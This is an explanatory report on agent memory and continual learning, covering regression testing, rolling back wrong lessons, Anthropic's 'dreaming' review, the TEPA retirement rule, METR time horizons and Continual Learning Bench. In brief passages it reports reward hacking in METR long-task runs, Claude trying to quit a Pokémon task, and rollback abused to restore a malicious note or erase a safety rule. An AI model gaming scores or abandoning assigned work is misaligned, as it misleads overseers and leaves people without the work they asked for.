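In April 2026, a change that made Claude Code worse passed weeks of internal testing. Anthropic had added an instruction to reduce verbosity, with limits of 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final responses (InfoQ, 2026). Broader tests during a later investigation found a 3% drop in quality for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. People wrote this instruction, but an agent could easily propose a similar one after users complained about long answers.

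The instruction was one of three faulty changes that affected different groups of users at different times. Anthropic says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which was hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Releasing one change at a time makes the cause of a decline easier to find, but limits how fast an agent can improve.

### How many trials a gate needs

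Small declines are hard to detect because an agent's results vary even when nothing has changed. Giampieri measured the same harness twice on the same tasks, and the results differed by 3.3 points. IBM's identical runs produced different results on about 19% of tasks.

For two versions with success rates near p, the number of independent trials needed per version to detect a difference of δ is about:

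n = 16 · p(1 − p) / δ²

The 16 is based on the common choices of a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equal and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. Squaring their sum gives 7.84, which is doubled to about 16 because both versions have random error.

If the old version succeeds 80% of the time, p(1 − p) is 0.16. Detecting a 2-point fall then takes 16 × 0.16 / 0.02² = 6,400 trials per version, or 12,800 in total, and the test would still miss a real fall of that size one time in five. Detecting a 10-point fall takes 256 trials per version, and detecting a 1-point fall takes 25,600.

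Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number of trials needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The number then depends on how often the versions disagree. If one passes and the other fails on 10% of tasks, detecting a 2-point fall in the pass rate takes about 2,000 pairs of trials. At IBM's disagreement rate of 19%, it takes about 3,700. The tasks should also be varied, because repeating 100 tasks 64 times gives a precise score for those tasks but much less information about the rest of the agent's work.

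Some gates use far less evidence. In the second phase of *SkillSpec* (2026), the system tests each candidate once on a fixed set of tasks and adopts it if it scores even slightly higher than the current version's saved score. Suppose it tries five candidates that have no effect, and every score varies independently. Ignoring ties, it has a five-in-six chance of adopting at least one, because the original has only a one-in-six chance of having the highest of the six scores. The lucky score then becomes the new saved score, so the system may reject the next useful candidate. SkillSpec uses the same tasks and random seed each time, which may reduce the variation, but fixing the seed did not eliminate it in IBM's tests. Its first phase is safer because it uses repeated paired trials.

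The number of results a test needs limits how quickly anyone can update an agent and still know that each update is safe. At ten releases a day, the shop would need 640 days to collect 6,400 live results for one version, so it has to rely mostly on replayed tasks. A large company can move faster. If an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and 5% of them go to a new version, a 2-point fall takes about 16 hours to detect. In five hours, the length of Cursor's update cycle, the same test could reliably detect only falls of about 3.6 points or more.

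Small losses can then accumulate without any single update failing its test. Detecting a half-point drop would take about 102,400 trials per version, but ten such drops add up to 5 points, which takes only about 1,000 trials per version to detect. A team that updates often should therefore also compare the current agent with one from several weeks earlier, using recent tasks so that the comparison does not favour outdated lessons.

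Rare harms are even harder to see in an average. If a lesson caused the agent to reveal a customer's card details in one task out of 10,000, the agent's success rate would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test of 6,400 tasks would have only a 47% chance of containing at least one leak, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 tasks. If the old version already leaked once in 10,000 tasks, detecting that the new one leaks twice as often would take about 235,000 tasks per version.

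Ordinary trials can't supply that much evidence for every new note. Developers can instead write tests for situations in which a particular lesson could do serious harm, such as refunds, deleted data or requests from strangers. They can also block the agent from taking some actions, regardless of its lessons. Once a lesson is in limited use, each report of serious harm needs attention, even if there are too few reports to change an average. AWS recommends sending such reports to immediate review, separately from routine ratings.

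## Correcting and removing wrong lessons

Some wrong lessons pass every test before release, and some correct lessons become wrong months later because the world changes. To correct a lesson that is already in use, someone has to notice the problem, find the lesson that caused it, replace or remove it, and repair whatever the agent did because of it.

Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found more focus on storing and retrieving information than on governing it, recovering from errors or discarding information. They call rollback, which restores an earlier state after an error, "the rarest capability". Their collection is selective, so the exact balance may differ in work they did not include.

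### Tracing a lesson to its source

Suppose the online shop's hosting bill doubles because the agent follows its false note and enlarges the server before every release. An engineer can start with the log of a recent session, which shows that the agent opened the note just before enlarging the server. The note's provenance identifies the session that produced it, and that session's log shows a harmless memory warning beside the real cause, the missing column.

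The engineer then follows the record forward from the note to find any summaries or skill files the agent made from it. Correcting only the note would leave those files in use. Somebody also has to shrink the enlarged server.

Ding and colleagues count any transformation of a stored item as part of its provenance, because a merged note can contain an error from any of its source notes. They use a separate term, recoverability, for whether a developer can roll back both the records derived from an item and the decisions it affected.

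Every change to one of Anthropic's hosted memory stores creates a permanent version, so a developer can see what changed and recover earlier text, according to Anthropic's documentation. But permanently deleting a whole store also deletes its versions, as i-SCOOP explains, and archiving a store is irreversible.

For an ordinary mistake, it is therefore safer to retire a note than to delete it, because the agent no longer sees the note but investigators still can. But if a note contains a customer's card number, the company may have to delete every version of it, and then loses the evidence of what the note affected.

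### Dreaming

An agent writes most notes during its work, before it knows how the work will turn out, but a later review can use the whole log. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced dreaming, a scheduled review that reads past sessions and memory stores, looks for patterns and edits the notes. According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on an Anthropic workshop, dreaming works on a copy of the store, so a developer can inspect the result and discard it.

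The clearest example in Anthropic's November 2026 study comes from Pokémon Red, a video game in which the player travels between towns. While playing, Claude could read and edit a folder of notes. To reach Cerulean City, it had to cross Mt. Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Claude used a Pokémon Center near the entrance as a landmark.

According to 机器之心, Claude wrongly noted that the Center was on the eastern side. When it left the building, it concluded that the cave was behind it and marked Mt. Moon as finished. A few steps later it fell down a one-way ledge, back onto the road it had arrived by. Its navigation tool did not show the ledge, so Claude decided it had walked too far west.

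Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. It then tried to stop playing, but an automatic reply from the harness made it continue. It retreated to an earlier town for healing and supplies and had not reached Cerulean City when the run ended.

Anthropic also ran dreaming on the folder that contained the false note. Claude compared the notes with the session records, found the mistake and rewrote the note. With the corrected folder, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and reached Cerulean City.

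Each fall had been evidence against the false note, but Claude explained the falls away and kept the note. The review succeeded because the records contained the correct location. This is a single example, and Anthropic chose a folder it knew contained an error. It shows that dreaming can repair a harmful note, but not what share of wrong notes it finds or how many correct ones it damages.

Agents can also use dreaming to build new material from old records. In another experiment, Opus 5 agents read about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought, and wrote a wiki of linked pages. They checked claims against the files and merged duplicate pages. Agents that answered 25 questions using only the wiki met 13% of the grading criteria after two sessions of dreaming and 48% after 128 sessions.

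Searching the original files without the wiki scored 53%. Using both search and the finished wiki scored 61%, with about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. The eight-point difference is uncertain because there were only 25 questions, but the wiki alone did no better than search, which is a reason to keep the originals available after summarising them.

In one legal task, the review process itself introduced errors. Several agents wrote contract terms into one shared table and overwrote each other's entries, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude examined the failures and revised the instructions so that each contract had its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word, and coverage improved. Exact quotations also make later correction easier, because anyone can check them against the contract.

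A corrected lesson helps only if it is in the agent's context when needed. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes a framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before each task. The right rule was in the context on just 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. Dreaming can move an important note into the text that the harness always loads, but that text must stay short because Claude follows long instruction files less reliably.

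### How newer models keep notes

An agent that saves fewer notes has fewer to correct when they become outdated. Anthropic compared the notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, and Claude Fable 5 had saved after about 10,000 steps of playing Pokémon. Sonnet 3.7 had won one badge and saved 413 files in 225 folders, with separate files for battles, items and characters it met. Fable 5 had won four badges and saved ten files, nine in two folders and a top-level file, global.md, which some accounts leave out of the count. InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду* (2026) puts the two collections at about 978,000 and 43,400 characters, so the older model had more than 22 times as much text to keep up to date.

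Sonnet 3.7's notes constantly went out of date because the game kept changing. Around step 10,000, the model began a fourth set of main folders. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and made no move in the game. Fable 5 saved plans, routes and rules it had worked out, and left out facts that the screen shows every turn, such as its money and position.

Fable 5 was also a much stronger model, so the badges don't show how much its notes helped. A test on Continual Learning Bench (CL-Bench) isolates the effect of memory better because each model also ran without it. Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, it received the correct one and could write a note for later questions.

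Sonnet 4.6 mostly left unchecked guesses scattered over several files. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had verified. Opus 5 was the first to complete the whole process. Most of its entries contained a rule, the reason for believing it, earlier answers and warnings about traps. Because the reason is recorded, a later session can test it as well as read the rule.

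The Korean account *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박정환, 2026) reports that average scores rose with memory, from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5, from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5. These agents always learned the right answer, and few agents in daily use get feedback that good.

Instructions about how to use memory had mixed effects. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of memory. Sonnet 4.6 often didn't open its notes. Its score nearly doubled when Anthropic told it to read them before answering and to test its explanations for mistakes.

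### Retiring facts that have changed

An agent cannot tell whether the world has changed since a log was written by checking a note against that log. It needs new evidence to detect the change and a rule for deciding when to remove the old entry. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a rule in a memory system of the same name.

Each TEPA entry has a key, which identifies its subject, and a value, which is the current claim. In the shop, the key might be "how to rename a column" and the value "keep both names during the release". Two pieces of evidence conflict if they have the same key but incompatible values. The system counts the observations that support an entry, s, and those that contradict it, f, and estimates the chance that the entry still holds:

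q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. This test alone would react slowly when a well-established rule changes, since an entry with 20 supporting observations would be retired only after 49 contradictions. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 once at least three results are available. If "recent" means the last three results, two failures are enough to retire an entry.

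Retired entries go into an archive that the agent's ordinary searches exclude. An entry can return to use if new evidence supports it, for example if the shop went back to its old release system.

In the main test, the tool that worked for a given kind of task changed without warning. The researchers ran 160 tasks with each of 50 random seeds. The table shows the share of tasks completed while the old choices were wrong.

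| Method | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| Append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use | 0.210 |
| Last write wins, which replaces a value after a new success | 0.210 |
| TEPA without retirement | 0.211 |
| No memory | 0.309 |
| Clearing memory after a detected failure | 0.796 |
| TEPA | 0.950 |

Append-only memory did worse than no memory because it kept supplying the old choice. Zhou and colleagues give a condition for when this happens. Let ξ be the chance that an outdated entry reaches the context, η the chance that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory is worse than nothing when:

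ξη > b

If an outdated entry appears in 80% of tasks and the agent follows it 60% of the time, it causes errors in 48% of tasks. The rest of the memory would have to raise the success rate by 48 percentage points to compensate. Retiring the entry prevents these errors without discarding the good entries, as clearing the whole memory would.

Simple replacement failed in this test because it stored only successful choices. An agent that followed an outdated entry kept failing, so it rarely had a success to replace that entry with. Replacement works much better when somebody states the new fact. On a set of such questions from MemoryAgentBench, replacement (last write wins) and TEPA both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. Replacement is enough for a customer's change of address, but retiring entries is more useful when the agent has to infer a change from its own failures.

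In a third test, users' preferences changed. After a full reversal, append-only memory scored 0.138, no memory scored 0.837, and a version of TEPA that tried out new entries before using them scored 0.872. Retiring old preferences prevented them from doing harm, but over the whole test, that version of TEPA was statistically indistinguishable from having no memory.

The tests of changing tools and preferences used fixed programs instead of a live language model, and the program solved the task every time once TEPA had the right entry. In real use, even a good rule sometimes fails by chance. If a rule works 90% of the time and failures are independent, at least two of any three results will be failures about 3% of the time. At an 80% success rate, this rises to about 10%. With a three-result window, TEPA would therefore sometimes retire good rules that the agent used often, although the archive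 would preserve them.

TEPA also depends on recognising that two statements concern the same thing. In the tests, keys came from a fixed scheme, but lessons in ordinary language are harder to match. For example, "Never remove a column during a release" and "delete card numbers on request" can conflict, but they might have different keys. TEPA scored only 0.040 on questions that required linking several facts.

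### Expiry dates

An expiry date can prompt a check when no contradiction has appeared. Suppose the shop's release procedures change at random, on average once every 180 days. The chance that a note is outdated after t days is:

1 − e^(−t/180)

About 15% of the notes would be wrong after 30 days, and keeping that share below 5% would require a check every nine days. Automatically deleting 30-day-old notes would lose far more good lessons than bad ones, since the other 85% would still be correct. It makes more sense to stop the agent from relying on an expired note until it has checked the current release system.

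A lesson's age is a poor guide to whether it is still correct, since a year-old fact may still be true when one recorded yesterday has already changed. In the MemoryAgentBench comparison, a method that favoured recent entries scored 0.510, below the 0.583 of append-only memory. If a developer knows what a lesson depends on, it is better to record that condition than a date. For example, the developer could mark the two-name rule as applying only to the current release system, so that a change of system would immediately trigger a review.

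### Undoing a note and undoing training

Restoring one note to an earlier version doesn't change the others, but restoring an entire memory store to last month's version also removes every good lesson the agent has learned since. Even a single deleted note may come back, because the earlier experiments on error reproduction suggest that a model that rereads the old sessions can write the same bad rule again. Keeping a record of the rejected rule and why it was rejected can help the next review recognise it.

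Suppose a developer instead updates a model's weights every week, update 12 introduces a bad lesson, and someone discovers it after update 20. The developer can restore version 11, but loses whatever the model learned in the nine later updates. Retraining from version 11 without the bad examples could recover much of that learning, if the developer kept the data and can identify those examples. The developer would also need to check the data from weeks 13 to 20, because users were responding to a model that already had the bad lesson.

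The alternative is to train the current version further to undo the lesson. Cursor did this when it started to count broken tool calls as failures. Further training preserves improvements made since the wrong lesson, but it may only partly reverse the damage, as happened with the safety training in the misevolution experiments. Either way, the developer has to repeat its tests on the new weights.

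Neither kind of rollback recovers the money if a false lesson led the agent to pay 200 refunds. Ding and colleagues argue that such outside effects should remain traceable to the stored information used to authorise them. Without that link, a company that has repaired its agent may still not know which customers to contact.

Rollback also needs access controls. The survey treats it as a new target for attack. For example, an attacker who could trigger a rollback might restore a malicious note that the company had removed, or erase a recent safety rule.

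### What a model can miss when it reviews notes

Dreaming uses a model to check notes that a model wrote. A log can help the reviewing model find a false statement, but only if the log contains the relevant fact and the reviewer distinguishes it from the agent's own claims. The Pokémon logs contained Claude's mistaken remarks as well as observations from the game. A reviewer that accepted those remarks as evidence could have confirmed the false location.

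Some wrong lessons are consistent with everything in the log. After seven balls failed to catch a Magikarp, an easy Pokémon to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded. It then saved a rule to change the rhythm after three or more failures. The log shows that the catch followed the change, but not that the change caused it. If each ball had a one-in-three chance regardless of timing, seven failures in a row would happen about 6% of the time, and the next ball would still work a third of the time. Only repeated throws with both rhythms could show whether the rule was useful or the catch was a coincidence.

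The logs would also support the shop's rule about raising the alarm threshold. A reviewer who looked only at the agent's sessions would not see the sales figures that could show the harm.

Repeated reviews cannot remove errors that the reviewer never recognises, and they may spoil correct notes, as the consolidation experiments showed. Suppose each review corrects a share c of wrong notes and makes a share d of correct notes wrong. If nothing else changes, the share of wrong notes settles at:

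w = d / (c + d)

Suppose each review corrects 80% of the wrong notes and damages 2% of the correct ones. A store of 1,000 notes that starts with 50 wrong ones then has 29 after the first review and eventually about 24, at which point each review damages about as many notes as it repairs. A developer can lower that number by having the reviewer change a note only when it can cite a specific observation that contradicts the note, and by testing the revised notes before the agent uses them. The reviewer may then leave more errors uncorrected, so rules that control payments or monitoring still need evidence from outside the logs.

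## Measuring learning compared with measuring capability and task length

A memory store can pass every check without making an agent better at its work. A developer can find out whether experience helps only by comparing the agent with a copy that has none. Most published scores for AI models don't include this comparison.

A capability benchmark gives an agent a set of separate tasks and reports the share it completes. The harness starts every task afresh, so the agent can't carry anything it learns in one task to the next. In Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the transcript of a talk, Parth Asawa of UC Berkeley compares this to watching a person who forgets each job before starting another. Researchers keep the tasks independent so that they can average the results into one number without worrying about task order.

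### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in human working time. Its 50% time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), is how long skilled people need for tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

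METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, which mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task, then runs each agent on the task six times, independently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original model of the results as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

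Here p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time. α reflects the agent's general ability, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is one half and ln 4 when p is 80%, so the two horizons that METR reports are:

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β) and t₈₀ = 2^((α − ln 4)/β)

The best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours in a May 2026 METR report, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The two horizons differ by a factor of eight, or three doublings, so β is about (ln 4)/3, or 0.46. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by about 0.63. An agent with these horizons would complete about 61% of six-hour tasks and 39% of 24-hour tasks.

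The table shows how quickly the 50% horizon has grown. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR. The other figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
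| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026, with harder and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

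Models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The exact horizons are uncertain, particularly for the strongest models. Version 1.1 of the task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured how long humans took on only five of them. It estimated the rest, and warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with that set. Changing the tasks can also change a model's horizon. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes when METR replaced version 1.0 with version 1.1.

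The trend in time horizons is steadier than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a plausible systematic error in those times could change each horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

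METR also has to check for reward hacking. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's account of the May report.

### Learning inside one task

METR's tasks include all the information needed to do them, so that the comparison between agents and people is fair. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, not someone who already knows the project. For the online shop, the time horizon would show how well an agent works on its first day, but not whether, after six months, it still forgets to keep both column names during a release.

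Long tasks test whether an agent can correct itself before it finishes. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An agent that keeps repeating a failed repair will score badly. But before the next run, the harness discards whatever the agent has learned.

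This can hide a weakness that memory might fix. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always fails because it doesn't know one fact, a note saved from the first attempt might be enough for it to succeed on the second. METR's runs are independent, so they cannot measure how often such a note would help.

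The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) tests learning within a task more directly. It puts an agent into an unfamiliar game without instructions, and the agent has to work out the rules and goal by playing. People can solve all the games. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, a version of OpenClaw with memory scored 5.2% on the public games in May 2026, while an agent that carried updated weights from game to game scored 63.1%.

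Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* reports a score of 96.15 for a GPT-5.6 agent, above a human baseline of 95.4. The agent writes a manual for each game, so by level eight it can consult what it verified on the first seven levels. Agno sells the software. It tested the agent on public games, which developers can study in advance, so the score may be lower on hidden ones. Neither source compares the same agent with and without its saved notes, so the scores combine the model's ability with the effect of the notes.

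### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (CL-Bench; Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate learning from capability. Each of its six tasks is a sequence of related problems, and an agent can do better on later ones by discovering something that they share. For each task, two or three specialists in the field checked that it was realistic and that experience should help.

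| Task | Problems | What an agent can learn | What changes on the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which channels have transmitters, even when they are silent | More channels become active in two later stages |
| Fixing software bugs | 19 | The layout and tests of a codebase | A second codebase replaces the first |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | Which factors affect survival across five studies | Each study names and measures different variables |
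| Answering database questions | 40 | Table names, codes and units | A migration alters the database after question 20 |
| Playing poker | 120 | The fixed habits of each opponent | The opponent changes four times |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How demand grows for each kind of product and place | The agent sees a different shop each year |

Joining existing benchmarks would not produce a test of learning, because solving one competition maths problem does little to help with the next. Asawa and colleagues hid facts that no model could know from training. In the database, for example, electronics prices are in cents while other prices are in dollars. An agent that has noted this and knows the table names may answer a question in one query instead of three.

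The migration then makes some of those notes false. It adds a column of updated electronics prices but leaves the old column in place, so an agent that follows its notes gets a believable wrong answer. Asawa says the agent is told about the migration and learns afterwards whether each answer was right. The migration is real concept drift, but most of the other changes are not. The radio channels, for instance, exist from the start, and the agent sees them gradually.

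### How to calculate gain

CL-Bench runs each agent in two ways. In the stateful run, the agent keeps whatever it has learned. For the stateless baseline, the harness wipes everything between problems. Gain is the first score minus the second. Because the tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide by the room the agent had for improvement:

normalised gain = (experienced score − stateless score) / (maximum score − stateless score)

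Suppose one agent scores 0.80 without experience and 0.82 with it, and the maximum is 1. Its normalised gain is 0.02/0.20, or 10%. Another agent goes from 0.50 to 0.75, a normalised gain of 0.25/0.50, or 50%. The second agent learned far more, but a company that needs the work done today should still choose the first, because it scores 0.82 and the second scores 0.75.

The division makes small changes look large when an agent already scores near the maximum. A fall from 0.98 to 0.97 is a normalised gain of −50%, even if one unlucky task caused it. CL-Bench mostly avoids this problem by using tasks on which agents start with low scores.

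### What the agents learned

The table gives the paper's averages over the six tasks, in percent. Reward measures how good the agent's work was with experience, on a scale where zero is GPT-5.4's score without experience and 100 is the maximum. "Full history" means the harness keeps the earlier conversation in the context. With a notepad, the model writes and revises its own notes. Cost is for one run through all six tasks.

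| How the agent keeps experience | Model | Reward | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.4 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 | 23.9 | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.3 |
| Full history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 | 19.5 | $49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.3 |
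| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 | 16.4 | $7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.8 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.2 |

The best agent achieved about a quarter of its possible improvement. Only a little of the shortfall is due to the maximum being slightly out of reach. Reaching it requires answering database questions without any queries, but an agent that answered every question correctly with one query each would still score 0.93 out of 1 on that task.

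Nearly half of the best agent's gain came from the 12 furniture forecasts, where its normalised gain was 71%. Its average on the other five tasks was 16%. Some of the forecasting gain comes from record-keeping, because the task deletes each year's sales data before the next year, and an agent with memory can save files that the stateless agent never sees.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. This is true of reward, and ACE did much worse despite costing the most. But with GPT-5.4, Mem0's gain was level with that of the full history, and Mem0 leads by 22.4 to 18.9 on the leaderboard on the *Continual Learning Bench* page of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped build the benchmark. The full history also had an advantage because the sequences were short and mostly fit into the context. An agent that has worked at the shop for a year would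 have to leave out most of its history.

Experience made agents worse in 16 of the 72 combinations of agent and task. The researchers often saw agents keep a false belief they had formed early, even after learning that their answers were wrong. Asawa suggests that an agent may find it harder to revise something it has confidently written into its memory. This explanation fits the experiments on consolidation, but CL-Bench did not test it.

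Agents also made the opposite mistake. In the furniture task, one agent received an overall score of 0.945, decided it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, and changed its forecast to about 228 beds a year with no growth. When the next score was 0.936, it decided the forecast had been too low and predicted a rise from 321 beds to 580 over five years. The agent had several years of experience by then but reacted mainly to the latest result, much like an estimate with too large a step size.

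### When reward and gain disagree

With a notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than GPT-5.4 on reward (3.5 vs. 8.0) but higher on gain (18.2 vs. 7.8). Taken literally, these scores mean that Sonnet learned more but performed worse.

The per-task results weaken this reading, because the reversal depends on the patient survival task, the only one in which the agent gets no score between problems. GPT-5.4's notes gave it a normalised gain of −48% on that task, while Sonnet's gave it 17% from a very poor start. On the other five tasks, the two had almost equal gains (19.0 for GPT-5.4 and 18.6 for Sonnet), and Sonnet had the higher reward, 20.0 against 14.2. Snorkel AI's leaderboard now shows Sonnet ahead on both measures, with a reward of 13.2 against 10.4 and a gain of 18.2 against 15.6.

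Poker is a clearer case and needs no averaging across tasks. Taking notes reduced Sonnet's winnings by about 202 big blinds (the unit of betting), from 317 to 115, and left GPT-5.4's unchanged at 81. Comparing only the scores with notes would wrongly suggest that Sonnet had made better use of its notes.

The baselines are also uncertain. Asawa and colleagues ran most of the experienced agents five times but each stateless baseline only once, so the published margins of error leave out chance variation in the baseline. GPT-5.4's stateless poker winnings ranged from 65 to 142 big blinds across five harnesses, and both the harness and chance may have contributed to that spread.

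### Stability and plasticity

An agent has to keep what is still useful from earlier work, which researchers call stability, and adapt when the work changes, which they call plasticity. Without enough stability, it relearns the same database every week. If it has too little plasticity, it keeps following the old release procedure after the company has replaced it.

CL-Bench estimates each by looking at where gain occurs. It divides a task into variants, which are stretches of similar problems, such as hands against one poker opponent. On the first problem of a variant, the agent has only its older experience to rely on, so gain there counts as stability. Gain on later problems in the variant counts as plasticity, because the agent has now had some feedback on the new conditions. In slightly different symbols from the paper's:

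stability = f₁ · (gain on first problems) / (maximum − stateless score)

plasticity = f₂ · (gain on later problems) / (maximum − stateless score)

f₁ and f₂ are the shares of first and later problems, the gains are averages, and the stateless score is the average over the whole task. The two parts add up to the normalised gain.

Suppose the shop's agent handles ten releases under one system and then ten under another. Without experience it scores 0.5 out of a maximum of 1, so it can gain at most 0.5. On the first release it has no experience, so its gain is zero. On release 11, the first under the second system, it follows an outdated note and scores 0.3, a gain of −0.2. These two releases are a tenth of the total and their average gain is −0.1, so stability is 0.1 × (−0.1)/0.5, or −2%. If the agent averages 0.75 on the other 18, a gain of 0.25, plasticity is 0.9 × 0.25/0.5, or 45%.

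Release 11 may have stopped customers from paying, yet the total of 43% still looks healthy. First problems are rare, so even a serious failure after a change barely affects the total. A company that cares about such failures should check the score just after each change as well as the average.

In the published results, Sonnet with a notepad was the most stable, but the full history and Claude Code adapted better. ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability. The exact figures are doubtful, because the paper gives one agent a stability of 13.5% on the radio task, which is more than this formula allows for three variants in 90 problems.

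The paper also separates failures of plasticity from failures of stability by where they occur, not by their cause. In the 15th patient study, an agent had to estimate survival for 36 groups, 28 of which depended on variables missing from that study. The agent had seen those variables in earlier studies, but it decided that the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same estimate. The paper lists this as a failure of plasticity because the study was the third in its variant. But the agent failed to use older evidence, which most people would call a failure of stability.

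### Familiar tasks and new ones

A positive gain can mean that the agent remembers old answers or that it has become better at a kind of work. Continual-ARC, a 2026 benchmark, repeats puzzles later, so an agent can solve them by remembering a tested solution. The benchmark exposed the retrieval problem described earlier, in which a stored rule often failed to reach the agent. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical copy whose memory is wiped between tasks, and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in.

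Lorica also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model with guidance from a stronger one. When two users shared the model, its success rate on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. Part of the improvement came from learning to use the agent's software, so the figure overstates how much better the model became at solving puzzles. Still, storing the answers to old puzzles would not have produced the improvement.

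The order and choice of tasks also affect the result. *AgentCL* compares ordinary task sequences with sequences designed so that later tasks reuse parts of earlier ones. An agent may show no gain on an ordinary sequence because the earlier tasks contained nothing useful for the later ones. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* evaluates an agent's memory of tasks and of users together, since a deployed agent usually needs both.

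### The case for each measure

A company choosing an agent has good reasons to look at capability first. A weak agent can score well on gain because it has more to learn, and so can an agent with a weak harness. On the current leaderboard, GPT-5.4 has a lower reward with Mem0 than with its full history (14.8 against 18.9) but a higher gain. The model is the same, so the likely reason is that the Mem0 version starts from a lower score. Asawa acknowledges that a system can look good on gain "because it starts out dumb" and recommends reporting reward, gain and cost together.

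Stronger models may also learn better, in which case a capability score would be a simple way to estimate both. Anthropic's comparison of model generations suggests this. Its scores on the CL-Bench database task imply normalised gains of about 59% for Opus 5 and 53% for Opus 5.5, if the maximum score is 1. The best agent on that task in the CL-Bench paper, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, gained 44%. Anthropic may have used a different setup, so the comparison is only a rough sign of progress.

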